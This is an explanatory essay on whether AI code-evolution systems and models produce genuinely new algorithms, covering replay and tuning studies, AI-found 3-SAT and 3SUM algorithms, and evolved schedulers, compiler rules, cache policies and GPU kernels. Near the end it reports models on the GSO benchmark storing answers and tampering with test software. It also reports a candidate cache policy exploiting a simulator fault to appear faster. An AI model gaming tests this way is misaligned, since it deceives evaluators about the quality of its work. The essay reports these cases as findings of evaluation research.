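If a breakthrough depended on one lucky output, the same prompt should rarely lead to it again. The researchers built a tool called EvoReplay to test this. For each of 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, they gave a model the original prompt ten times. The replays almost never produced the same program, but nearly all the programs they produced ran, and in the median case they reached 76% of the original score.

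The 76% refers to the whole score, not to the improvement, so the researchers go too far when they conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program isn't. If a breakthrough raised the best score from 90 to 100, a replay that scored 76 would have lost the entire gain and done worse than the program in its prompt. The replays do show that a model can write many different working programs from the same starting point, but a breakthrough may still need several tries.

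A higher score can also come from fitting the evaluator's particular test cases. AtCoder's problems have public and private tests, so the researchers could check 30 runs on tests that the search had never used. By their count, nine runs improved on the private tests, nine got worse, and 12 did not change. Six of the nine declines were small, but on one problem the ShinkaEvolve system lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests despite a better public score, while another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606. In these short runs, a record on the public tests was poor evidence of a better program, though longer searches with better models may behave differently.

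### The tuning gap

To separate new structure from better constants, the researchers write a program as *p* = *s*(θ). Here *s* is the program's structure and θ (theta) is the list of constants in it. In the cache rule from the $7 search, for example, *s* is the formula and θ includes the 20 points that an item gets for each past request. If *f* is the evaluator's score, the best result that tuning can achieve with a fixed structure *s*₀ is

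*f*_tuned(*s*₀) = max over θ of *f*(*s*₀(θ))

and the tuning gap is

Δ(*s*₀) = *f*_evolved − *f*_tuned(*s*₀),

where *f*_evolved is the best score in the whole run. A large positive gap means that tuning *s*₀ could not have achieved what the search did, so the search must have found a better structure. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning *s*₀ would have done at least as well.

Trying every value of θ is impractical, so the researchers had a language model choose up to eight constants in a program and suggest a range for each. They then tested 24 combinations with Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores so far to decide what to try next. A longer search might find better constants, so the true gap could be smaller than the measured one.

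Of 36 programs taken from the middle of evolutionary runs, tuning improved 22, left eight unchanged and made six worse. The tuned score matched or beat the final result of the evolutionary run for 13 of the 15 programs where the two were compared.

The most striking case was a Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution reached a score of 0.521 in 100 rounds. Tuning a program from the middle of the same run raised its score to 0.886, which is 0.365 higher than evolution's.

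The tuned program got its structure from the search's edits to the seed program, so this result doesn't show that a standard tuning tool could have done everything the search did. Measuring how much those edits contributed would require tuning the seed program too. If the tuned seed reached only 0.5, say, most of the rise to 0.886 would depend on structure that the search had found, and the run would have contained a much better design than its own score suggested. If the tuned seed reached 0.88, the structural changes would have contributed almost nothing.

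The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that once a search has a promising structure, asking a language model for more edits can be a poor way to choose its constants. This also complicates comparisons between search systems, since one system can look more inventive than another only because its programs happened to have better constants, or more constants that were easy to adjust.

### Simple baselines

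If the ideas come mainly from the language model, a search might work without most of its evolutionary components. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* with two simple methods. The first gives a model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The second asks for 20 programs, randomly picks three of those that ran, regardless of how well they scored, and puts them into the next prompt. It repeats this for ten generations before starting again.

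They compared these baselines with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had $20 to spend per problem. The random sampler matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the sampler with examples did so on six. Five of the problems show the range of results:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampler | Sampler with examples |
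|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of the differences may be luck. But both baselines also beat it on eight of ten AtCoder contest problems. The systems also designed scaffolds for answering competition maths questions. All the search methods, including the random sampler, chose designs that had scored well by luck on a small set of questions, and a simple majority vote among several answers did better on new questions. The random sampler found a scaffold about as good as a ten-answer vote only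 after Gideoni and colleagues had it retest its best candidates on more questions.

These results are hard to reconcile with Novikov and colleagues' own tests. When they gave AlphaEvolve the same seed program every time instead of letting it build on earlier results, it did much worse on both matrix multiplication and touching spheres. The difference may depend on how many steps a problem needs. Building on earlier programs should help most with problems like the matrix program, which took 15 successive edits. The results for touching spheres seem to fit this explanation, since AlphaEvolve beat both baselines by a wide margin. But ShinkaEvolve also builds on earlier programs, and it did worse than the baselines. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, and either could explain its lead.

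The prompt can affect the result. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre. The system reached its best known result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the task. When two systems are given different prompts, a difference in their results may therefore come from the advice in the prompts.

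The formulation of the problem mattered even more. In the uncertainty inequality, the task is to choose the coefficients of a formula that make a certain quantity as small as possible. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with a short formula, and every search improved this to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the formula to avoid numerical errors and allowed it to have more terms. With the same $20, all three methods now reached 0.3482. Changing the space of possible solutions improved the result about 20 times as much as searching the old space had. A language model might well have suggested the longer formula if someone had asked, but in these systems the formula is part of the evaluator, which the search can't change.

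## Are the algorithms AI found for classic problems new ideas?

An evolutionary search needs a score to guide it, but only a proof can settle whether a problem has a fundamentally faster algorithm. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs, found by their models, that several classic problems have faster algorithms than most experts had thought possible. Researchers have since analyzed some of these algorithms to see which parts were already known.

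### 3-SAT and the floor under it

Computer scientists compare algorithms by asymptotic running time, which is how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*. An algorithm that takes 3*n*² + 50*n* steps runs in O(*n*²) time, because the notation keeps only the fastest-growing term and drops constant factors. When the input is large enough, an algorithm with slower growth takes fewer steps, whatever the constant factors. When *n* is 60, *n*² is 3,600 but 2^*n* is about 10^18, which would take a computer that does a billion steps a second about 36 years.

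3-SAT is the standard example of a problem that seems to need the second kind of growth. The input is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", each with three variables. The question is whether some choice of true or false for the *n* variables makes every clause true. Many practical problems in chip design, scheduling and cryptography can take this form (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*).

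Trying every choice takes 2^*n* steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618^*n*. By August 2026 the record was about 1.307^*n*, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems. Written as powers of two, the last two running times are about 2^(0.69*n*) and 2^(0.39*n*).

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which, if true, limits this progress. It states that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Nobody had proved it, but hundreds of papers assumed it to show that other problems are hard. The target in the catalogue entry was only a base slightly below 1.307, and the entry listed ETH as the reason not to expect much more.

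### Two refutations

OpenAI announced on October 26 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. For a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as

(*n* + *m*)^O(1) · 2^O(*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*))

The first factor is small by comparison. In the second, the exponent per variable is a constant times log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually drops below any floor *c*, however slowly. The algorithm also counts the satisfying choices, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within a day or so, with a different algorithm that also counts them.

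Both companies had a proof in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Lean doesn't check whether the theorem as entered is the one intended, so a person still has to read the statement. Szeider read OpenAI's for *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it correctly states a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes ETH.

An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, or very roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of understanding and checking its result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis had just been disproved. They received no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo reportedly called the first version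 they saw completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before the release.

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each wrote a simpler proof that gives up some speed for clarity. Kintali's abstract, which Cook quotes, lists four ingredients of OpenAI's proof: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation. Impagliazzo and Paturi had themselves developed sparsification with Francis Zane. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. In their statement on AI in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reproduced by Cook (2026), they credit the main ideas of their construction to themselves and call ChatGPT "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches.

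The speed of these simplifications shows that the original contained an idea people could learn and then improve on. If the models had succeeded by checking an enormous number of cases, nobody could have put the argument into 18 self-contained pages.

### How Anthropic's algorithm works

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) gives the clearest outline of Anthropic's method. Suppose that the clauses of a formula fall into *K* groups, and that each variable appears in exactly two groups. Each group has a table with a 1 for every setting of its variables that satisfies all its clauses, and a 0 for every other setting. For any assignment of true or false to the formula's variables, multiplying the *K* corresponding table entries gives 1 if the assignment satisfies the whole formula and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up these products over all assignments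 gives the number of solutions. Real formulas are less tidy, but sparsification helps bring them into a similar form.

Adding the products one by one is just exhaustive search. The algorithm does it faster in three steps:

1. Two groups that share a variable each have their own copy of it, so the sum contains a test that the copies agree. The algorithm takes a bundle of these tests and replaces it with a sum of simpler terms, some positive and some negative, that comes to exactly the same value.
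2. Each term is now cheap to compute if one combines the groups in the right order, and the order can differ from term to term. The algorithm merges groups accordingly.
3. The merged groups form a smaller network of the same kind, so the algorithm applies itself again.

Each extra level of this squares the number of groups the method can handle. It also multiplies the exponent by a constant, which is 1/√2 in the version that Majdoddin analyses. Starting from four groups, purely for illustration, that gives:

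| Levels | Groups | Exponent, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 0.25 |

Every level doubles log *K* and divides the exponent by √2, so the exponent falls in proportion to 1/√(log *K*). This is why the running time contains the square root of the logarithm. It also suggests that the algorithm has no practical use, since cutting the exponent to a quarter takes billions of groups.

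Several of the pieces are old. With four groups, the signed sum uses the eight-square identity, an algebraic result from the early 19th century that expresses the product of two sums of eight squares as another sum of eight squares. The identity is most naturally understood through the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Anthropic cites three works on octonions alongside the literature on satisfiability and tensor networks (sums of products of tables, like the one above). Few people would have all three subjects in mind at once, though a language model has been trained on text about all of them.

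Anthropic's method combines two older ways of computing such sums and can need fewer steps than either, according to a comparison by Majdoddin, who developed the proofs with Claude. One older method merges the tables in a single fixed order. The other splits the sum into many terms, each a product of separate pieces. Anthropic's method splits the sum into terms and then gives each term its own merging order, so it includes both older methods as special cases. It has no advantage with up to three tables. With four, where each link between tables can take *N* values, both older methods need at least *N*^4 steps, while the new one needs about *N*^3.93 on current estimates of the speed of matrix multiplication.

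That is good evidence of novelty, because the combination can do something that neither of its parts can do alone. The advantage is absent in the simplest cases, tiny in the next ones, and adds up to something important only after a great many levels, which may help explain why nobody had found it. Researchers who believed ETH had little reason to examine that many levels.

OpenAI's algorithm falls outside the family that Majdoddin analyses, so two companies' models reached similar bounds using different approaches. They did this within a few weeks of each other, 27 years after the hypothesis appeared, so a single lucky output is unlikely to explain the results.

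### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers and then, for each one, looks for two others that cancel it. This takes about *n* steps per number, or *n*² altogether. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the distance between every two of *n* points in a network, and the textbook method takes *n*³ steps. Decades of work had produced faster methods for both, but nobody had lowered the exponents.

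*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the running-time exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP, using an algorithm that Claude discovered. Both results have machine-checked proofs in Lean.

Much of the method behind Claude's fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths was already known. Researchers argue that a problem B is hard by writing a reduction, a recipe that turns any 3SUM problem into a case of B. If 3SUM is hard, B must be hard too. The same reduction also turns a fast algorithm for B into a fast algorithm for 3SUM. Both 3SUM and shortest paths reduce to a question about triangles in sparse networks, which many experts had considered one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. Claude's algorithm solves a lopsided version of that question quickly, and known reductions, with small changes, turn it into fast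 algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

The lopsided question has an everyday form. Suppose *N* people belong to various of *D* clubs, and someone wants to know, for a long list of pairs of people, how many clubs each pair has in common. The list contains one in every √*D* of the *N*² possible pairs, so with 10,000 clubs it contains one pair in 100. Comparing the listed pairs one at a time takes 10,000 steps each, or 100*N*² in total. Fast matrix multiplication computes the answers for all the pairs in slightly more than *N*² steps, but 99% of those answers are useless. The new algorithm needs about *N*²/*D*^0.063, which is 0.56*N*² in this case if one ignores constants. That is less than one step for each possible pair. It works as follows:

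1. Arnold Schönhage published an identity in 1981 that computes two unrelated things together: the nine products of three numbers with three others, and a sum of four further products. Separately they take 13 multiplications, and together they take ten.
2. Like Strassen's method, the identity also works on blocks within blocks. Each level turns one calculation into ten smaller ones, which produces a tree with 10^*L* multiplications at its tips after *L* levels. Don Coppersmith used such a tree in 1982 to multiply long, thin matrices.
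3. Each multiplication at a tip takes one number from each matrix. The algorithm prepares these numbers once per block and reuses them.
4. It then skips every branch of the tree that none of the wanted answers depends on.

The first two steps are more than 40 years old. Alman and Vassilevska Williams present the last two as the new idea, and they use most of their analysis to show that the skipping helps.

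The method saves multiplications because answers share most of their tips, each of which takes one multiplication. With four clubs, each answer depends on ten tips, while comparing two people directly takes four multiplications. But only one of the ten tips is used for that answer alone, and each of the other nine is used for 19 answers. If a tree can produce *M* answers and somebody wants half of them, that takes *M*/2 unshared tips and at most 9*M*/19 shared ones. The total is at most about 0.97*M* multiplications, compared with 2*M* for the direct method. The saving grows with the number of clubs.

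### Why experts had missed it

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had both set records in matrix multiplication, so they were as well placed as anyone to find this algorithm. They mention in a footnote that they had tried the same general approach with the Coppersmith–Winograd identities, which underlie the modern records, and with others, but without success. Those identities are better for multiplying whole matrices. Schönhage's identity is sparse, with only one of the ten terms contributing to each of the nine separate products, and this makes the skipping effective.

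The settings were also misleading. If the aim is to compute every answer, the best choice of *L* keeps the running time close to *N*², but the analysis then doesn't show that skipping branches saves any time. The version Alman and Vassilevska Williams publish uses an *L* nearly twice as large. Without the skipping, that would raise the running time to about *N*²*D*^0.2, so the change looks like a mistake until the last step is in place. Claude found this design even though, as expected from the argument about likely continuations, a search that accepts only improvements can't easily reach one like it.

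An Anthropic employee was using an internal Claude research model to study open problems in cryptography, one of which concerned constructions that are secure only if a certain clique problem is hard. Claude's task was to verify and improve those constructions. Instead, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input, it developed an algorithm that undermines the assumption behind them, first for typical cases and then for the worst case. People had posed the open problem, but Claude decided to attack the assumption, whereas BACON's designers gave it the question along with the data.

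Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of Claude's reductions with known ones, and worked out further consequences, including a version that answers questions about single pairs on demand. They say the paper's main algorithm is still essentially the one they received.

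### A saving of less than 2%

In practice, the new exponents save almost nothing. Ignoring constants, going from *n*² to *n*^1.9992 divides the number of steps by *n*^0.0008. For a billion numbers, this is about 1.017, a saving of 1.6%. Halving the number of steps would take 2^1250 numbers, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. This calculation also leaves out the constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

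For shortest paths, an older algorithm by Ryan Williams is a better choice at any realistic size. It divides the *n*³ steps by a factor that grows like 2^√(log *n*). With hidden constants set to 1, this factor is about 44 for a billion points, while the new algorithm's factor is 1.01. The new algorithm becomes faster only when *n* exceeds 2^4,000,000.

The 3-SAT algorithms are even further from practical use. Even if the hidden constant in OpenAI's bound were 1, the exponent would not fall below the earlier record of 0.39*n* until *n* reached about 2^560. The true figures are much larger. Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that the version of OpenAI's algorithm in the main text tries every possibility for any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A second version, in an appendix, does so below 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No input that large fits into a computer, so in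 practice the algorithm that refuted ETH is an exhaustive search.

A usable algorithm would need another structural change, not just better engineering. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin lowers the size at which Anthropic's proven bound beats the best earlier algorithms from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is still 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. Majdoddin also shows that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid, whatever its constants, can beat the earlier algorithms on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

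The theoretical consequences have limits too. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that the result gives no faster method for the travelling salesman problem, because restating that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 can replace ETH for many of its former uses. The weaker hypothesis rules out, for example, any algorithm that runs in 2^(*n*^0.99) steps, and the new algorithms are much slower than that. 3SUM has no such simple replacement, but some problems that researchers had called hard because of it are no easier than before. For example, the fastest known way to check whether any three of *n* points lie on a line still takes *n*² steps.

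None of this makes the ideas less new. Complexity theorists have long valued algorithms that nobody will run, including the ones behind the best exponents for matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 multiplications is easier to use, but it surprised experts much less. The 2026 results are valuable because they show that a supposed barrier doesn't exist.

### What is left of the recombination view

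Experts had spent decades failing to find the algorithms AI found for 3SUM and 3-SAT, or had believed that such algorithms could not exist, so the algorithms were certainly not in the training data. Mappouras's claim that AI systems have not invented a new method is therefore wrong. A general way to compute selected entries of a matrix product in less time than it takes to write the product down is the same kind of invention as his own example, the fast Fourier transform, even if it is not as useful.

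A model has also proposed an algorithm for multiplying large integers that is faster than the record one, which runs in O(*n* log *n*) time. David Harvey, who helped find the record algorithm, writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) that most experts believed no faster one was possible. By contrast, he remarks, most of the other astonishing results in the same release "were at least supposed to be true". Harvey had not checked most of the details of the new algorithm, but he thought the result plausible and credits the model with "brilliant ideas".

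Schönhage's identity, Strassen's recursion, sparsification and the octonions all came from people, which supports the recombination view. Boden would probably call both algorithms combinations, though unusually deep ones. But human inventors recombine ideas too, and two leading experts had tried a similar combination without success. "Recombination" is still a fair description of how the models found the algorithms, but it no longer implies a limit on what they can produce.

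The 3SUM result is also harder to credit to the people who set up the search, because there was no seed program or list of permitted parts, and the employee had asked for something else. Luck is harder to rule out, because Anthropic's token counts cover the sessions that succeeded and don't show how many others produced nothing.

These results strengthen the view that AI systems invent only where results are easy to score, but the view has to be extended to include tasks where results can be proved. A program that timed candidates would have rejected all these algorithms, since they are slower than the old ones at every size anyone can test. For 3SUM, the Lean check came after the paper was complete, so it can't have guided the search. But a claimed algorithm either has a valid proof or doesn't, and a model can look for gaps in its own reasoning as it works. Most software has neither an easy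 score nor a proof. No theorem settles whether a database or a compiler has a good design, and a replacement has to run faster than the old one on real machines.

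## Do AI systems produce new designs for working software?

Researchers can score a scheduler or a compiler without a proof by running it on recorded workloads. Since 2025, they have used such scores to evolve cloud schedulers, compilers, processor caches and GPU code. These searches have often beaten the best human version by changing its structure, though nearly always with parts that engineers already knew.

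### Four problems from Berkeley

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, applied OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to 11 problems from computer systems research. Two months later, the same Berkeley group published *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which covers ten problems, most of them the same, with newer models and three search systems. Both papers describe these four in detail:

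- **Spot instances.** Cloud companies rent out spare machines for 60% to 90% less than the normal "on-demand" price, but can take them back at any time. The scheduler has to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible.
- **Expert placement.** Some language models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The program spreads them over GPUs, with extra copies of the busy ones, so that no GPU has too much to do.
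- **SQL queries that call a language model.** The model reads a table row by row and can reuse earlier work when a row starts with the same text as a previous one. The program reorders rows and columns to increase this reuse.
- **Transaction scheduling.** Database transactions that touch the same data have to wait for each other. The program looks for the order that finishes soonest.

| Problem | Human baseline | October 2025 | December 2025 |
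|---|---|---|---|
| Spot instances, one region | Uniform Progress, from a prize-winning 2024 paper | 7% better savings | 6% better savings |
| Spot instances, several regions | A simple extension of Uniform Progress | 26% cheaper | 17% cheaper |
| Expert placement | A private AI lab's code, about 19.5 ms | 3.7 ms | 1.5 ms |
| SQL queries | A published greedy algorithm | Similar reuse, 3 times as fast | Similar reuse, 3 times as fast |
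| Transactions, all known in advance | Shortest Makespan First | 34% shorter schedule | 60% shorter schedule |

These are the best results from searches that cost no more than $30 each. In December, Cheng and colleagues ran every search three times, and the average results were weaker. On spot instances in one region, one of the three search systems beat Uniform Progress, and the other two did worse than it with both models tested. The best AI average beat the human design on eight of the ten problems. The December paper also reports some gains inconsistently, giving both 34% and 60% for transactions.

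### One scheduling policy, taken apart

Suppose a job needs 10 hours of computing and has to finish within 20. Under Uniform Progress, the job should do half an hour of work for every hour that passes, so after six hours it should have done three. If it has done only 2.5, it is behind schedule and runs on a spot instance if one is available, or on an on-demand machine if not. A job that is ahead of schedule uses spot instances when they are available and otherwise usually waits.

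This works badly when spot instances come and go quickly. If a new machine takes 12 minutes to set up and disappears after 15, the job gets three minutes of work from it. A job that is behind keeps accepting such machines and falls further behind.

The best policy from the October search looks at spare time instead. In the example, 14 hours remain and the job needs 7.5 of them, so it has 6.5 hours to spare. The policy also records how often spot instances have been available lately and for how long at a stretch, and uses this to class conditions as stable, moderate or unstable. Slightly simplified, it then works down this list:

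1. If there is no time to spare, use an on-demand machine.
2. If spare time is running low, lock onto on-demand machines until spot instances have been available steadily for a while.
3. If the job is rebuilding its reserve of spare time after a bad spell, stay on demand until the reserve has recovered.
4. If the job is on demand for any other reason, switch back only when a spot instance looks safe.
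5. If a spot instance is available and conditions look stable, use it.
6. If they don't, but there is plenty of spare time, wait.
7. Otherwise, use an on-demand machine and start rebuilding the reserve.

In the example, the new policy would skip the 15-minute machine and wait for a better one, which Uniform Progress never does. The change is structural, because the new policy has a memory and several modes that the old one lacked. But engineers have long used its parts: moving averages, safety margins and rules, like those in thermostats, that make it harder to switch back than to stay put. In Boden's terms, the new policy is a sensible combination.

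In the December experiments, searches that began with a crude greedy policy did better than searches that began with Uniform Progress. Starting from Uniform Progress seems to have kept the model close to that policy's logic.

### Where the other gains came from

The public program for placing experts sorts them by load and puts each one on the GPU with the smallest total load so far. Each choice depends on the ones before it, so the computer has to make them one at a time. The evolved program assigns the sorted experts to the GPUs from left to right, then from right to left, and so on. An expert's place in the list determines its GPU, so the computer can place all of them at once. With four GPUs and loads of 90, 80, 70, 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10, the pairs are 90 + 10, 80 + 20, 70 + 30 and 60 + 40, so every GPU gets 100. Going from left to right both times would give 130, 110, 90 and 70.

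Fantasy sports leagues use the same zigzag order to pick players. The private lab's program also used it, but that code isn't public, so Cheng and colleagues think the models are very unlikely to have seen it. The search therefore probably rediscovered the idea for this problem. It then made its program faster than the lab's through better ordering and data handling. At first the zigzag didn't help, and it sometimes made the balance worse. It helped only when the search applied it at several stages of the program.

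The SQL result consists mostly of efficiency improvements. The new program counts repeated values once instead of repeatedly, divides the table fewer times and avoids slow library calls. It also orders the columns in each row by a simple new rule, which puts columns that match the previous row first, with the longest values at the front.

Transaction scheduling gave the weakest evidence of invention. In the original version of the problem, the scheduler has to work quickly and without exact information about which data each transaction will touch. For that version, the search found only Shortest Makespan First, the best known algorithm, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that the paper about it was in the model's training data. When those restrictions were removed, the October search found an algorithm that tries every transaction in every position and then swaps pairs. With 500 transactions,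 one pass tests 250,000 complete schedules. Shortest Makespan First was built for a scheduler that doesn't have time for that, and nobody had published an algorithm for the easier version. Much of the 34% improvement may therefore come from the extra computing.

Cheng and colleagues make a better case for originality by citing methods that the searches took from other fields. One program uses Alexander Hamilton's 18th-century method for allocating seats in Congress to decide how many copies of each expert to make. Another orders transactions with a kind of election, in which each pair counts as a vote on which should go first. A database specialist might well not think of either method. But the search that found Hamilton's method had stalled until the researchers added a hint about proportional allocation, so they deserve part of the credit.

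### Compiler rules

A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. As it does so, it decides whether to inline each function call, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function's code. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write a new inlining rule for LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, starting from a rule that never inlines anything. After a day and a half, AlphaEvolve had produced a rule that made a Google search program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's human-written rule did. The new rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, although LLVM's rule also has to serve goals other than size.

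Copying code usually makes a program bigger, but if a function has only one caller, inlining removes both the call and the original function. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gain to this exception. Compiler engineers know about it, and LLVM's rule already gives such functions a bonus, but the search found a simpler rule that makes more use of it. The freedom to write the rule mattered, since the gain levelled off at 4.27% when the model could only combine 38 measurements that engineers had chosen.

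Making programs faster was harder. From the same starting point, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule left the test program 2.4% slower than LLVM's did, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not beaten LLVM after 100 rounds. When Gemini 3 Pro continued from the older model's best rule, it achieved a 0.61% speedup. For register allocation, which decides what a processor keeps in its fastest storage, the search replaced an intricate priority rule with a single constant, and performance fell by only 0.15%.

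### Processor caches and prefetchers

Processor designers test ideas in simulators, where a policy is C++ code that a model can rewrite. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain et al., 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design eviction policies for a processor's cache. The search started from Mockingjay, the best published policy, which predicts when a program will next need each item. After 18 days, it had produced a policy that made the simulated processor 0.9% faster than Mockingjay did on a standard set of workloads. Winning policies designed by people typically improve on the previous winner by 1% to 3%.

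On recorded Google workloads, a two-day search produced Policy62, which beat the best earlier policy by 5.3% and kept none of Mockingjay's main components. Policy62 works much like an older policy called SHiP, which keeps a score for each instruction that loads data. SHiP updates these scores when the cache evicts an item, while Policy62 learns sooner because it updates them at every access. It also labels each score, so that two instructions that share a slot don't affect each other's scores. A search can therefore abandon the structure it started with. But SHiP was among the policies that the researchers used in their prompts, so the model already had a similar design to work from.

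One early candidate appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4% because of a fault in the simulator, which lost any data that the policy wrote past the cache. The processor looked faster because it was skipping work, and the simulator could not detect that the program's results would be wrong.

In *ArchAgent v2*, Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved on to prefetchers, which predict what data a program will need and load it early. Their design beat the human winner of a 2026 championship by 0.3% overall under the championship's rules. It was about 2% ahead on a single core with limited memory bandwidth, but about 1.5% behind on several cores.

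They also studied more than 12,000 candidates from one search, using the nine labels from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. On the path from the seed to the best program, 65% of the changes were mainly architectural. In the earlier study, about a tenth of all edits had that label, but that figure also includes edits that did not lead to a best program.

This search changed the structure repeatedly, yet Gonzalez and colleagues see "limited novelty" in the result. The design adds new pattern trackers and a component that learns which of them to rely on. The researchers compare each addition with similar devices in earlier work and call the tools "good synthesizers". A design can evidently change a great deal without containing a new idea, so structural change alone is not reliable evidence of invention.

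People also decided how to divide the work. A prefetcher for three levels of cache was too much for one search, so the team evolved one level at a time and then refined all three together. *Agentic Architect* (2026), a similar project, explicitly assigns the human architect to set the conditions of the search and the agent to explore within them.

### A GPU kernel with a familiar strategy

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. In a public competition, engineers wrote kernels for TriMul, an operation in the protein-folding system AlphaFold. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) presents TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model while the model works on a single problem. Its TriMul kernel took 12% to 51% less time than the best human entry on each of four types of GPU. Without the extra training, the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model would not have made the top five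 on an H100, the GPU the team used for training.

TriMul spends much of its time moving data. A simple version writes each intermediate result to memory and reads it back for the next step. The new kernel merges several steps to reduce these reads and writes, stores numbers at lower precision, and uses an existing library for the big matrix multiplication. The competition's organisers described this as "similar to the current best human solutions, but executed on better", because most people had not merged the more complicated steps. They also warned that the lower precision could cause numerical errors in full-scale use. In a second competition, TTT-Discover's kernels were not significantly better than the best human one.

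### What agents do when asked to speed up code

Researchers choose the problems for projects like these, and successful projects are more likely to be published. Benchmarks with a fixed list of tasks give a better idea of what agents usually do. The AlgoTune benchmark tests whether agents can write faster versions of 154 functions, many of them from well-known scientific libraries. In 2025, its developers found that agents achieved "impressive surface-level speedups" but were "unable to come up with novel algorithms". One of the largest gains, a 142-fold speedup, came from replacing plain Python with calls to a fast linear algebra library.

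The best score at that time was 1.72, and GPT-5.2 has since reached 2.05, according to a later AlgoTune leaderboard. The higher score doesn't show whether newer models have started to find new algorithms, and somebody would have to read the programs to find out. The score is a harmonic mean of the speedups, as the research group Epoch AI explains, so it gives little weight to rare, large gains. For example, a 142-fold speedup on one task and no improvement on another average out at 1.99.

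*GSO* (2025) uses optimisations that engineers have already made to real software and asks agents to match them. An attempt succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the human speedup. Scores have risen quickly:

- At launch, the best model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, as GSO's developers report.
- Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%, and the GSO team thought newer models had become better at long, exploratory changes.
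- The Stanford AIMS Lab now lists 44% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40% for GPT-5.5.

Some of this progress may not be real. The GSO team caught leading models storing answers for reuse or tampering with the test software, and it now publishes adjusted scores too. But many of the human optimisations involve several files, so agents that match them without such tricks must be doing more than calling a faster library. However, a person found each speedup first, so GSO tests skill more than invention. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), which also sets optimisation tasks in real repositories, also found that the agents of its time produced few new algorithms.

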